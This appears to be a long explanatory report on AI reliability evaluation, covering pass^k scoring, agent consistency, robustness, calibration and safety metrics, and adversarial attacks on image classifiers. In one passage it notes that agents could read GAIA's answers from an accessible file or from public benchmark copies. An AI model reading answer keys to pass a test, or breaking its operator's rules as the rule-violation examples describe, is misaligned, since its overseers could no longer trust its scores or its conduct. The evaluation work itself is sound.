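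Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts that it failed in only some runs. Taking the most common of several answers can help only with prompts that the model sometimes gets right.

Models differ in how many of their failures come from prompts they never solve. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores imply that it failed about 11 prompts every time, and that these account for about nine-tenths of its failed runs. It behaves like Agent A, which always failed the same tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is closer to Agent B. It had an 83.6% chance of solving a prompt at least once in four runs, but a 52.6% chance of solving it all four times.

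### What the strict score adds

Kelly and colleagues argue that single-run accuracy hides serious unreliability, but the drop from 97.8% to 92.4% does not prove this by itself. Family pass^4 requires a model to succeed in all 16 runs, so it can never be higher than average accuracy and will usually be lower for any model that makes mistakes. The size of the drop is therefore more informative than the fact that there is one.

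GPT-6.2 Astra's observed rate of 16 successes in a row is 92.4%, higher than the roughly 70% (0.978¹⁶) expected if its failures were independent, because the failures cluster on a few prompts. Six failures could spoil six families if they were scattered over the exam, but they spoil only one if they all fall on the same prompt. Clustering within prompts alone would raise the rate to 90.4% (0.975⁴), since the model's pass^4 on a single prompt is 97.5%. The remaining two points come from clustering within families, where a model that fails one prompt is slightly more likely to fail another. For Claude Opus 5.5, the observed rate is 63.0%, compared with 23% if all runs were independent and 59% if only the prompts were.

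When one of the top 12 models failed in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three in every run. Repeating one prompt would therefore miss many weaknesses that a slightly different prompt would reveal.

The strict measure changes the ranking very little. Of the 153 possible pairs among the 18 models, only two switch order when ranked by family pass^4 instead of single-run accuracy. In both pairs, the family scores are less than two points apart, well inside the margins of error. A buyer who only wanted to know which model was best could have used single-run accuracy. Family pass^4 is more useful for judging whether the best model is dependable enough. That model's single-run accuracy of 97.8% sounds nearly perfect, but its family pass^4 of 92.4% means that about one family in 13 would contain a failure.

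The models' ranking is less stable when accuracy is lower, because models can differ more in how their successes are distributed. Among the older models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10.7 points below Gemini 3 Flash on single runs but 1.2 points above it on whole families. The reversals are larger on agent tasks. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), Kimi K3 succeeded in 29% of single runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 28%, but their pass^8 scores were 0% and 18%. Kimi's successes were spread over many tasks that it could not solve consistently, while Gemini solved a smaller set every time.

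Kelly and colleagues also argue that the leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because their family pass@4 is close to 100%. This is the weakest part of their case, because a model can reach 100% without ever solving one of the prompts, as the last row of the worked example shows. It is fairer to compare pass@4 with pass^4 on the same prompt. For GPT-6.2 Astra these are 97.9% and 97.5%, so retrying would help on almost no prompts. On the few prompts it fails, it seems unable to find the answer at all.

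### Prompts chosen because models failed them

Every prompt had to make at least one model fail before it could enter the exam, so the scores are a poor guide to how often models fail on everyday questions. At the end, the researchers also dropped one variant from each family, and if none was faulty, they removed one that models usually got right.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, used a similar filter. Its organisers rejected any question that leading models could answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). GPT-4o's score of 2.7% was therefore partly a result of how the questions were selected. For Humanity's First Exam, Google is now running a three-week contest with $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that the best models fail, according to Rojas's *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*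 (2026).

The filter is a smaller problem for comparisons between models. None of the 18 models was among the seven that the researchers used to select prompts, and 16 came out after the writing was finished. Newer models may still share weaknesses with older ones from the same company, which would put a company at a disadvantage if much of the filtering relied on its older models.

The exam's main contribution is its estimate of how dependable models are, which is also the result that the selection of questions distorts most. The exam shows that current models fail some questions that most people find easy, but it can't be used to estimate how often an agent will mishandle a refund for the retailer. To estimate that, the retailer should take a random sample of its own customers' requests and write three variants of each, without discarding any that are easy for models.

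### A model can be consistent and wrong

Evaluators sometimes measure only whether a model gives the same answer on every run, since this requires no answer key. But a model can repeat a mistake. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, splits agreement into the share of cases in which all runs give the right answer (pass^k) and the share in which all runs give the same wrong answer.

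An eye-chart experiment shows how large a share of a model's consistent answers can be wrong. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their ordinary chat apps. It used the "tumbling E" chart, which is designed for people who cannot read Roman letters. The patient says which way each E faces. On four of the charts, all 61 letters faced the same way. The researchers called a model self-consistent on such a chart if it gave the same direction for every letter, whether or not that direction was right.

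Gemini, in its faster mode, was self-consistent in 96% of these trials, but it gave the correct direction for only 43.0% of letters across the study's E charts. It read the right-facing chart well, but its accuracy was 11.0% on the left-facing chart, 1.4% on the downward one and 0% on the upward one. In most of its errors, it answered "right". Wasif and colleagues suggest that a model falls back on the letter's familiar form when unsure, though they did not test this explanation.

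The study measured consistency within one answer, which is easier to achieve than consistency across separate runs. It did not always record the exact model version, and its numbers may not apply to other tasks. But a buyer who screened the models by self-consistency alone would have approved the least accurate one.

Agreement between different models was a much better guide to accuracy in this study. A model's rate of agreement with the majority answer had a correlation of 0.998 with its accuracy, although each model's own answers counted towards the majority. The method fails when most models make the same mistake, and Humanity's First Exam suggests that they often struggle in the same places. Fifteen of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial question.

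Pass^k avoids this trap because it counts only correct runs. But it mixes accuracy with repeatability, so a low score could reflect a problem with either. *SEATauBench* (2026) separates them by dividing pass^k by pass@1, which gives the chance that a success will be followed by *k* − 1 more on the same task. For *k* = 4 on Humanity's First Exam, this chance is 99.7% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 77% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The ratio should always be reported alongside accuracy, because a model that always solves the same one task in a hundred and always fails the rest would score 100%.

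### Choosing *n* and *k*

Pass@k is appropriate when something reliable checks the output, with *k* set to the number of attempts the user can make. Otherwise pass^k is the better measure. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for work on business software, reports pass^5 and omits pass@k because retries do not match its intended use. The two measures can give very different scores. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate commercial products, Kimi K3 scored 87.6% on pass@3 and 58.8% on pass^3.

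For pass^k, *k* should be a number of successes that somebody will rely on. A firm that lets a model write a weekly report and reviews the reports once a month might choose 4. For an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a day, a *k* that matched the volume would be too large to be practical, and even at 99.9% accuracy, the chance of a day without errors is only 37%. The expected number of errors is more useful for such an agent, and pass^k with a small *k* can show whether the errors fall on the same requests.

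*n* must be at least *k*, and preferably much larger. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs, for an estimated pass^8 of 2.2%. One more success would have raised the estimate to 20%, and two more to 100%. An estimate that changes this much with one or two runs is of little use for a single task. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time.

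The variance formula that Milletarì and Kundu derive shows how quickly extra runs help. This table applies it to pass^4 for tasks with a true success rate of 80%:

| Runs per task | Typical error, one task | Typical error, average of 100 such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 points | 4.9 points |
| 6 | 37 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 28 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 19 points | 1.9 points |

However, more runs per task do not make up for too few tasks. Suppose an evaluator can do 600 runs, and the model's success rates on different tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Six runs on each of 100 tasks would estimate the model's average success rate on similar tasks with a typical error of 3.3 points. Twenty runs on each of 30 tasks would have a typical error of 5.5 points, because the extra runs per task give no information about tasks outside the sample.

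A perfect record on one task can also mislead. Six successes in six runs give a pass^4 of 100%, but a model with a true success rate of 61% would pass all six about one time in 20. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure.

For the retailer, these figures suggest spending most of the budget on testing as many different requests as it can afford, with eight to ten runs each and *k* set to 4. It can reserve the 300-run tests for the few requests where a mistake would be expensive. It can also run a small pilot to check whether eight runs are enough. *VitaBench* (2025) did this by making 32 runs and drawing smaller samples from them to see how far their averages differed from the full result. Evaluators should publish *n* and *c* for every task with the matrix, so that a reader with a different use in mind can calculate pass^k for another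 value of *k*.

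## Measuring how agents behave, fail and judge their own work

Pass^k records only whether each run ended correctly. The retailer also needs to know whether its agent works in a similar way each time, still works when the order database is slow, recognises doubtful cases, and does little damage when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure these with twelve metrics in four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their study is close to a complete evaluation matrix, and most of its formulas are simple enough to calculate by hand.

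The study covered 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One benchmark was GAIA, whose 165 questions are easy for people but take several steps, such as browsing the web, reading a spreadsheet and running code. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, excluding the 24 of its 50 tasks with known errors. On each benchmark, all the models used the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and returns the results. The study did not cover deliberate attacks.

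Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### Consistency

The protocol calls for five runs of each task. Where a model allows it, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero. Users often choose a higher temperature, so their agents may be less consistent than these. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the four metrics are:

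- **Outcome consistency** = the average over tasks of (2p − 1)²
- **Action mix** = 1 − the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between two runs, which is 0 when both use each type of action equally often and 1 when they have no action in common
- **Action order** = 1 − the average edit distance between two runs, meaning the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence
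- **Resource consistency** = e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of a cost divided by its mean, averaged over costs such as money, time and calls to tools

A task scores 1 on outcome consistency if all five runs have the same result, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Agent A, which always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks, scores 1. Agent B, which has an 80% chance of solving each task, scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

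B's score would average close to 0.36 only with a very large number of runs per task. With five runs, it would average 0.49, because all five runs agree by chance on some tasks. In general, using *K* runs raises a true score of *C* by (1 − C)/K on average. An evaluator with five runs can correct for this by subtracting 0.2 from the average score and dividing the result by 0.8.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the first preprint used a formula that gave a task zero if even one run differed. With five runs, Agent B would have averaged about 0.33 under that formula, so preprint scores are not comparable with the corrected ones.

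Outcome consistency depends partly on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues call their metrics independent of it. An agent that fails every task scores 1.0, and an agent with average accuracy *a* cannot score below (2a − 1)². On GAIA, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page, Claude 3 Haiku answered 12.9% of questions correctly and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 79.2%, yet both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency, the highest score. Given their accuracy, the lowest possible scores were 0.55 for Haiku and 0.34 for Gemini. If each agent's scores are rescaled so that its minimum is 0 and perfect consistency is 1, Haiku scores 0.64 and Gemini 0.76. Evaluators should compare agents of similar accuracy or rescale the scores this way.

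The action metrics matter to anyone who has to audit an agent. Suppose the retailer's agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays. On the next run it takes the same three actions but checks the policy first. The action mix is identical, so it scores 1.0. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the action order scores 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

For resources, suppose that four runs cost 10 cents each and a fifth run costs 60 cents. The mean and standard deviation are both 20 cents, so the CV is 1 and the score is 0.37. An agent like this is hard to budget for even if every run succeeds.

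The project's documents differ on two details. Princeton University's *Methodology* page uses the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while the paper uses the divergence itself. If one run is half searches and half edits and another is all searches, the paper's version gives 0.69 and the page's version gives 0.44. The page also includes the cost of all runs, while the paper includes only successful ones. Anyone building a matrix should state which versions they use.

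### Robustness

The three robustness metrics share one formula, which divides accuracy under some change by ordinary accuracy and caps the result at 1:

- **Fault robustness** = min(accuracy with failing tools / ordinary accuracy, 1)
- **Environment robustness** = min(accuracy with altered formats / ordinary accuracy, 1)
- **Prompt robustness** = min(accuracy on paraphrased requests / ordinary accuracy, 1)

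An agent whose accuracy falls from 40% to 38% under a change has a robustness ratio of 0.95, and one that falls from 90% to 80% has a ratio of 0.89. The first counts as more robust, although the second still succeeds more than twice as often. The same thing happens on τ-bench, where Claude 3 Haiku has an average robustness of 0.979 and GPT-5.5 has 0.973, but their ordinary accuracies are 20.5% and 79.5%. A matrix should give the accuracy under the change next to the ratio.

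The cap also makes random error look like weakness. Suppose a change has no effect on an agent that is right 80% of the time. If the agent happens to get 84% in one test and 76% in another, it scores 1 and 0.95. Without the cap, the first score would be 1.05 and the two would average 1.

The researchers made each tool call fail with a probability of 20%. Of these failures, 30% were timeouts, 25% were server errors, 20% were refusals because of too many requests, and 15% were lost connections. In the other 10%, the tool returned incomplete, malformed or empty data.

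The agent sees few of these faults because the test's own code retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent sees a failure on only about 2% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per task would see at least one failure on about 19% of tasks. It would receive incomplete, malformed or empty data, which it could mistake for a real answer, about once in 500 calls. The retailer should inject more of these data faults and let its agent handle the retries.

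The environment test changes the format of information without changing its meaning. In τ-bench, a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", "14:00:00" becomes "2:00 PM", and the whole reply arrives inside an extra layer of data. The test makes the same kind of change to the names the agent must use when calling a tool.

For the prompt test, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each request in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences. It had instructions to keep all the information, but the only filter Rabanser and colleagues describe removes paraphrases under ten characters. In one of their examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The paraphrase mentions France and asks directly about Paris, which saves the agent two steps. Other paraphrases might make a task harder, so somebody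 should check a sample before treating a fall in accuracy as sensitivity to wording.

### Predictability

When an agent finishes a task, the researchers show it the full record of its work and ask for a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the result is correct. Other methods read a model's internal probabilities or train a separate predictor, but users of commercial models rarely have access to the internals, and a predictor needs labelled examples. Three metrics compare the confidence *c*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

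- **Calibration** = 1 − the expected calibration error. To find the error, sort the results into ten bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the results.
- **Discrimination** = the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. Statisticians call this AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Guessing gives 0.5.
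- **Brier score** = 1 − the average of (c − y)², which reverses the usual version so that higher is better

These three invented agents are each right on 80% of tasks:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% when right, 88% when wrong | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 95% when right, 30% when wrong | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

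The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find its errors. The second is overconfident whenever it is wrong, yet the retailer could catch all its mistakes by sending every case with confidence below 90% to an employee. The two agents would tie on predictability in the study because they have the same Brier score, the only measure it uses to summarize predictability.

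The Brier score also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always gives its true success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 if it is right half the time and 0.91 if it is right 90% of the time. Discrimination is the first column to read for a buyer who wants to route doubtful cases to people. Calibration matters more when someone has to set a threshold in advance or estimate how many errors will get through.

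### Safety

Safety here means only that an agent keeps to its rules and does limited damage when it breaks them. GPT-4o judges each run by checking its record against a list of rules. On τ-bench, the agent must not change a booking without the customer's agreement, refund the wrong amount, skip an identity check or make exceptions for customers who plead or threaten.

- **Compliance** = the share of tasks with no violation
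- **Harm score** = 1 − the average severity of the worst violation, counting only tasks that have one, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high
- **Combined safety** = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

A broken rule counts against compliance even if it causes no harm. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that skips the identity check because the caller gives a booking number. The caller is the account holder, but a stranger could have guessed the number.

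The combined score multiplies the chance of a violation by its average severity, which can hide a large difference in risk. Suppose one agent breaks a rule in 1% of cases, always gravely, and another does so in 4% of cases, always mildly. The first has a compliance of 0.99 and a harm score of 0, and the second has 0.96 and 0.75. Both have a combined safety of 0.99 because the weights treat one grave violation as equal to four mild ones. If a grave violation is a hundred times as bad as a mild one, the first agent is 25 times as risky as the second. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would similarly hide rare disasters.

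The severity scale is also inconsistent. The judge rates each problem from 0 to 10, and its instructions label 6 to 8 as "high", with the exposure of personal data as an example. But the formula converts scores above 5.5 and up to 8 to "medium", so a leak of a customer's data would usually get half the maximum weight.

The judge is the weakest part of the study, and Rabanser and colleagues list checks against human judgement as future work. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) found that an AI judge asked once per answer approved between 38% and 94% of the incorrect answers it saw. He tested judgements of correctness rather than rule-breaking, but the GAIA results suggest a similar problem. One of the GAIA rules forbids stating false information as fact, yet every agent scored at least 0.98 for compliance,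 including Claude 3 Haiku, which got 87% of the questions wrong. Some of those failures may have been missing answers, but the judge, which had the record of the run and the rules but no answer key, probably overlooked many false ones.

The retailer can avoid much of this problem by using ordinary code to check whether a refund matches the order and whether an identity check came before the payment. It needs an AI judge only for rules that require interpretation, and an employee can review a sample of the judge's verdicts.

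### A complete set of scores for three models

Put together, the twelve metrics make a long column for each model. These are the τ-bench scores from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*:

| Metric | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
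| *Accuracy* | *20.5%* | *60.3%* | *79.5%* |
| Outcome consistency | 0.761 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Action mix | 0.760 | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Action order | 0.613 | 0.754 | 0.815 |
| Resource consistency | 0.783 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| Fault robustness | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Environment robustness | 0.938 | 0.894 | 0.919 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.000 | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Calibration | 0.329 | 0.728 | 0.890 |
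| Discrimination | 0.411 | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier score | 0.380 | 0.695 | 0.844 |
| Compliance | 0.359 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Harm score | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.400 |
| *Overall reliability* | *0.70* | *0.81* | *0.89* |

Overall reliability is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. Within consistency, outcomes, actions and resources have equal weight, and the two action metrics share the weight for actions.

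The scores are given to three decimal places, which is more precision than 26 tasks can provide. They also seem to come from three runs per task rather than five. GPT-5.5's 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs, the total for three runs per task, but no number of successes in 130 runs, the total for five, rounds to 79.5%. If there were three runs, the outcome scores mean that GPT-5.5 had mixed results on five tasks, GPT-5.2 on six and Claude 3 Haiku on seven, so the highest and lowest scores in that row differ by only two tasks. GPT-5.5's discrimination score would be based on 16 failed runs, and the two newer models would differ in compliance by a single run.

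Some differences are far too large to be noise. Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. Haiku's discrimination score of 0.411 means it tended to be slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

### Results for all 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Averaged over both benchmarks, the models range from 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 in overall reliability. Reliability lags by less than these raw scores suggest, because even a very weak agent scores high on several of the reliability metrics. Going from Claude 3 Haiku to the most reliable agent closes 58% of the gap to perfect reliability and 70% of the gap to perfect accuracy.

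Two successive OpenAI models provide clearer evidence. On GAIA, accuracy rose from 33.2% for GPT-5.2 to 62.8% for GPT-5.5, but the consistency of outcomes across runs barely changed, from 0.58 to 0.60. Overall reliability rose from 0.72 to 0.79, mostly because fault robustness improved from GPT-5.2's unusually low score of 0.62.

Calibration has improved the most. Claude models generally have the best scores, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most accurate model on GAIA, at 79.2% according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, but it had the lowest discrimination, 0.57, compared with 0.73 for Claude 3 Haiku. The retailer could therefore switch to a much more accurate agent and find it harder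 to pick out the cases that need an employee.

Rewording a request reduced accuracy more than faults or new formats did. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for fault robustness and all 15 scored at least 0.91 for environment robustness, but prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the highest overall reliability on GAIA scored 0.77 for prompt robustness, as its accuracy fell from 68.5% to about 53% when the questions were worded as if typed in a hurry. The effect was smaller on τ-bench for most of the newest models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because a customer-service agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can start a completely different web search.

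The researchers find it surprising that agents handle technical failures well but changes of wording badly. The contrast is less surprising given that few faults reached the agents. The results show that these agents can cope with an occasional error message, but don't show whether they could cope with an unreliable database.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs, but they did not test this. Some of the pattern may come from the metrics. A weak model that fails the same tasks every time scores well on outcome consistency. Action scores use only successful runs, according to the *Methodology* page, and a weak model's successful runs will mostly be on easy tasks with fewer possible routes.

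The agents' mix of actions was also more consistent than the order of those actions. Rabanser and colleagues call this a "what but not when" pattern and interpret it as a sign of unstable planning. The formulas would produce some of this gap for any agent, because a change in the mix usually changes the sequence too, while reordering the same actions changes only the sequence.

Removing faulty tasks changed the scores by more than many model upgrades do. The errors that Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned τ-bench describes include wrong passenger details and answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights when the policy forbids it. An earlier round of results, in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives the effect for one model at a high reasoning setting:

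| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | All 50 tasks | 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| Calibration | 0.676 | 0.810 |
| Discrimination | 0.623 | 0.747 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.844 | 0.894 |
| Compliance | 0.892 | 0.923 |

These figures imply that the agent's accuracy was about 34% on the 24 faulty tasks. Those tasks also made the agent look more overconfident than it was. A buyer who sees poor calibration should check the answer key for errors before attributing it to the model.

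### Whether capability makes the metrics redundant

The objection that capable models will be reliable anyway applies to these twelve metrics too. Besides noting that models are still far from perfect accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks, so that the gap remains. The tracker's averages for the 15 agents show how good a proxy accuracy already is:

| Score | Correlation with accuracy |
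|---|---|
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.93 |
| Overall reliability | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.91 |
| Consistency | 0.54 |
| Discrimination | 0.53 |
| Robustness | 0.31 |

The objection is largely right about the overall score, which ranks the agents much as accuracy does. Predictability varies far more between agents than consistency or robustness, so it dominates the average, and the Brier score depends heavily on accuracy. A buyer who added only the overall reliability score to a matrix would learn little beyond what accuracy already shows.

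The objection is much weaker for consistency, discrimination and robustness. Two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9% scored 0.55 and 0.67 on outcome consistency. Among three agents with accuracies between 79% and 80%, discrimination ranged from 0.54 to 0.66. These correlations are uncertain. With a sample of 15, the true correlation for consistency could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.82, and random error in the tests would also lower the correlations. Still, the results are a good reason to test these three properties directly.

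### When a high score is not wanted

A second objection is that some users don't want high scores on every dimension. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas each time is consistent but useless, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say users can change the weights, leave out a dimension, or treat one as a diagnostic rather than a target.

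That is a sensible answer for a buyer with a particular use in mind, but the published overall ranking then suits only those who want equal weights. Even outcome consistency can favour the wrong agent, since it ranks Agent A above Agent B for a programmer who can retry until the tests pass.

### Using the metrics for another agent

The scores describe a model together with its scaffold, and the study tried only one scaffold on each benchmark. A product with different tools and instructions could score quite differently. While preparing the final version, the researchers also found that agents could read GAIA's answers in a file they could access or look them up in public copies of the benchmark. Every task with an Excel file had failed because a piece of software was missing. Princeton University fixed these faults.

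The models tested are also no longer the newest. In late November 2026, the tracker still had the same 15 agents, with nothing later than Gemini 3.5 Flash. It had no results for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so it cannot show whether these newer models are as sensitive to wording or as poor at spotting their own errors.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say they could not use this definition for agents in general because people disagree about what counts as a failure, nobody can list everything an agent will face, and an agent's tools and surroundings keep changing. They offer the twelve metrics as a working substitute.

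The retailer is in a better position than the researchers, because it has a written refund policy, a record of past requests and a fixed set of tools. It can estimate something close to the engineers' probability by running the agent on a random sample of its own requests. Its matrix should include outcome consistency, prompt robustness, discrimination and compliance, and it should list serious violations individually. It can leave out action order, because it only needs the identity check to come before payment, and a rule covers that.

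## Testing attacks and unfamiliar inputs separately

The twelve agent metrics cover accidental faults and rewordings, but not deliberate attacks. Most evidence on how resistance to attacks relates to accuracy on unfamiliar inputs comes from image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. Researchers can define exactly what counts as a small change to an image and can train hundreds of classifiers to compare.

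### What each test estimates

Let *f* be a model, *x* an input and *y* the right answer. The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. *P* is the distribution of ordinary inputs, *Q* is the distribution in a new setting, and Δ is the set of changes an attacker may make.

- **Clean loss** = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over inputs from *P*
- **Adversarial loss** = the average over inputs from *P* of the largest ℓ(f(x + δ), y) for any δ in Δ
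- **Shifted loss** = the average of ℓ(f(x), y) over inputs from *Q*

Subtracting these from 1 gives clean accuracy, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution (OOD) robustness.

For images, Δ usually lets the attacker slightly change every colour value, measured from 0 to 255. The usual limit is 8 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and 4 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. People can hardly see such changes. For the retailer's agent, Δ might be any text a customer could put in an email, and *Q* might be next year's requests.

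*Q* normally keeps the same set of possible answers. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes familiar objects in a new context, such as a sketch of a dog, from objects that were absent from the training data. A classifier with no label for zebras cannot classify them correctly, so a test with new objects does not measure the same thing as a test with familiar objects in new contexts.

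In general, neither kind of loss limits the other. Fog changes colour values by far more than 8 levels, so a model could withstand every change in Δ and still fail on every foggy picture. Another model could be right about nearly all foggy pictures while an attacker could make it fail on any of them with a tiny change. Three CIFAR-10 classifiers that Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) list in *OODRobustBench* show how far apart the columns can be:

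| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to handle corrupted images | 96.6% | 83.5% | 1.0% |
| Trained against attacks (most robust listed) | 93.3% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Trained against attacks (least robust listed) | 83.3% | 65.0% | 43.3% |

The classifier that does best on shifted images has almost no resistance to attack, but a buyer who saw only its results in the first two columns would choose it.

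An attack test limits how badly a model can do on a noise test in one case, when every shifted input is an ordinary input plus a random change from Δ and the right answer stays the same. For each input, the average loss over random changes cannot exceed the loss under the worst change, so this is also true when losses are averaged over all inputs. If a classifier is right on 70% of images whatever an attacker does within 8 levels, random noise within 8 levels cannot push its accuracy below 70%.

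This guarantee rarely covers the noise that people test. For example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the colour range moves about three-quarters of the values by more than 8 levels. The guarantee also requires knowing the true adversarial robustness, which is very hard to compute.

### Measuring resistance to attack

The standard attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent (PGD):

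1. Calculate how a small change in each colour value would affect the model's error. This is the gradient, and it requires access to the model's internals.
2. Move every value one small step in the direction that increases the error.
3. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit.
4. Repeat, often between 10 and 100 times, and check whether the model's answer is now wrong.

Accuracy measured under attack is an upper estimate of a model's accuracy against the best possible attack, because a better attack might succeed on images where the tested one failed. *RobustBench*, a leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), reduces this problem by running the same four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that works, and one, called Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs.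 Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

Even AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness. One defence had a reported accuracy of 52.4% under attack. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and Square Attack lowered it to 7.4% when run from 30 random starting points instead of one. Square Attack has no access to the model's internals, yet it did better than attacks that do, which suggests that the defence had made the gradients useless without removing the weakness. RobustBench now flags any model for which Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points. It also excludes models that answer partly at random, give no useful gradients or run an optimisation for each answer, since standard attacks are unreliable against them.

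Certification methods can instead prove a lower limit on accuracy under attack, but Croce and colleagues say this limit is often far below the true accuracy. A matrix should therefore report the lowest accuracy measured under any attack and name that attack.

### Measuring accuracy on unfamiliar inputs

An OOD test needs no search for a worst case, only a new set of labelled inputs. These are common ones for ImageNet classifiers, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe them in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*:

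| Test set | Images |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photographs for the original classes |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 pictures in other styles, such as art and cartoons, from 200 classes |
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that a model called ResNet-50 finds hard |
| ImageNet-C | Ordinary test images with 15 kinds of artificial noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five strengths |

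ImageNet-A does not fit the definition of OOD robustness neatly, because it was built from images that ResNet-50 misclassified. ResNet-50 and closely related models are therefore at a disadvantage on it.

Researchers often report ImageNet-C results as a mean corruption error. For each kind of damage, the evaluator divides the model's error rate by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and averages the ratios. Lower scores are better, and a score of 50 means the model's error rate is roughly half of AlexNet's.

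Testing models at only one strength of shift can mislead. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's lead over another may disappear when the same shift becomes just slightly stronger. An average over strengths also hides this, so the matrix should include separate results for at least a mild and a severe version of the shift.

AdvGLUE is a well-known attack test for language models. It alters the sentences in standard language tasks with misspellings, synonyms and distracting phrases that fooled earlier models. Because these sentences are fixed, they aren't tailored to the weaknesses of the model under test, so a good score is weaker evidence of robustness than a good score against AutoAttack. A common OOD test restyles ordinary sentences. Deniz and colleagues used this method in the study that found a correlation of 0.75 between adversarial and OOD robustness.

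### How well clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

Theory only loosely limits how much accuracy can change on shifted inputs. The standard guarantee is that clean and shifted accuracy differ by no more than a measure of the distance between *P* and *Q*. If that distance is 0.3, a model with 90% clean accuracy could score anywhere from 60% to 100% on the shifted inputs.

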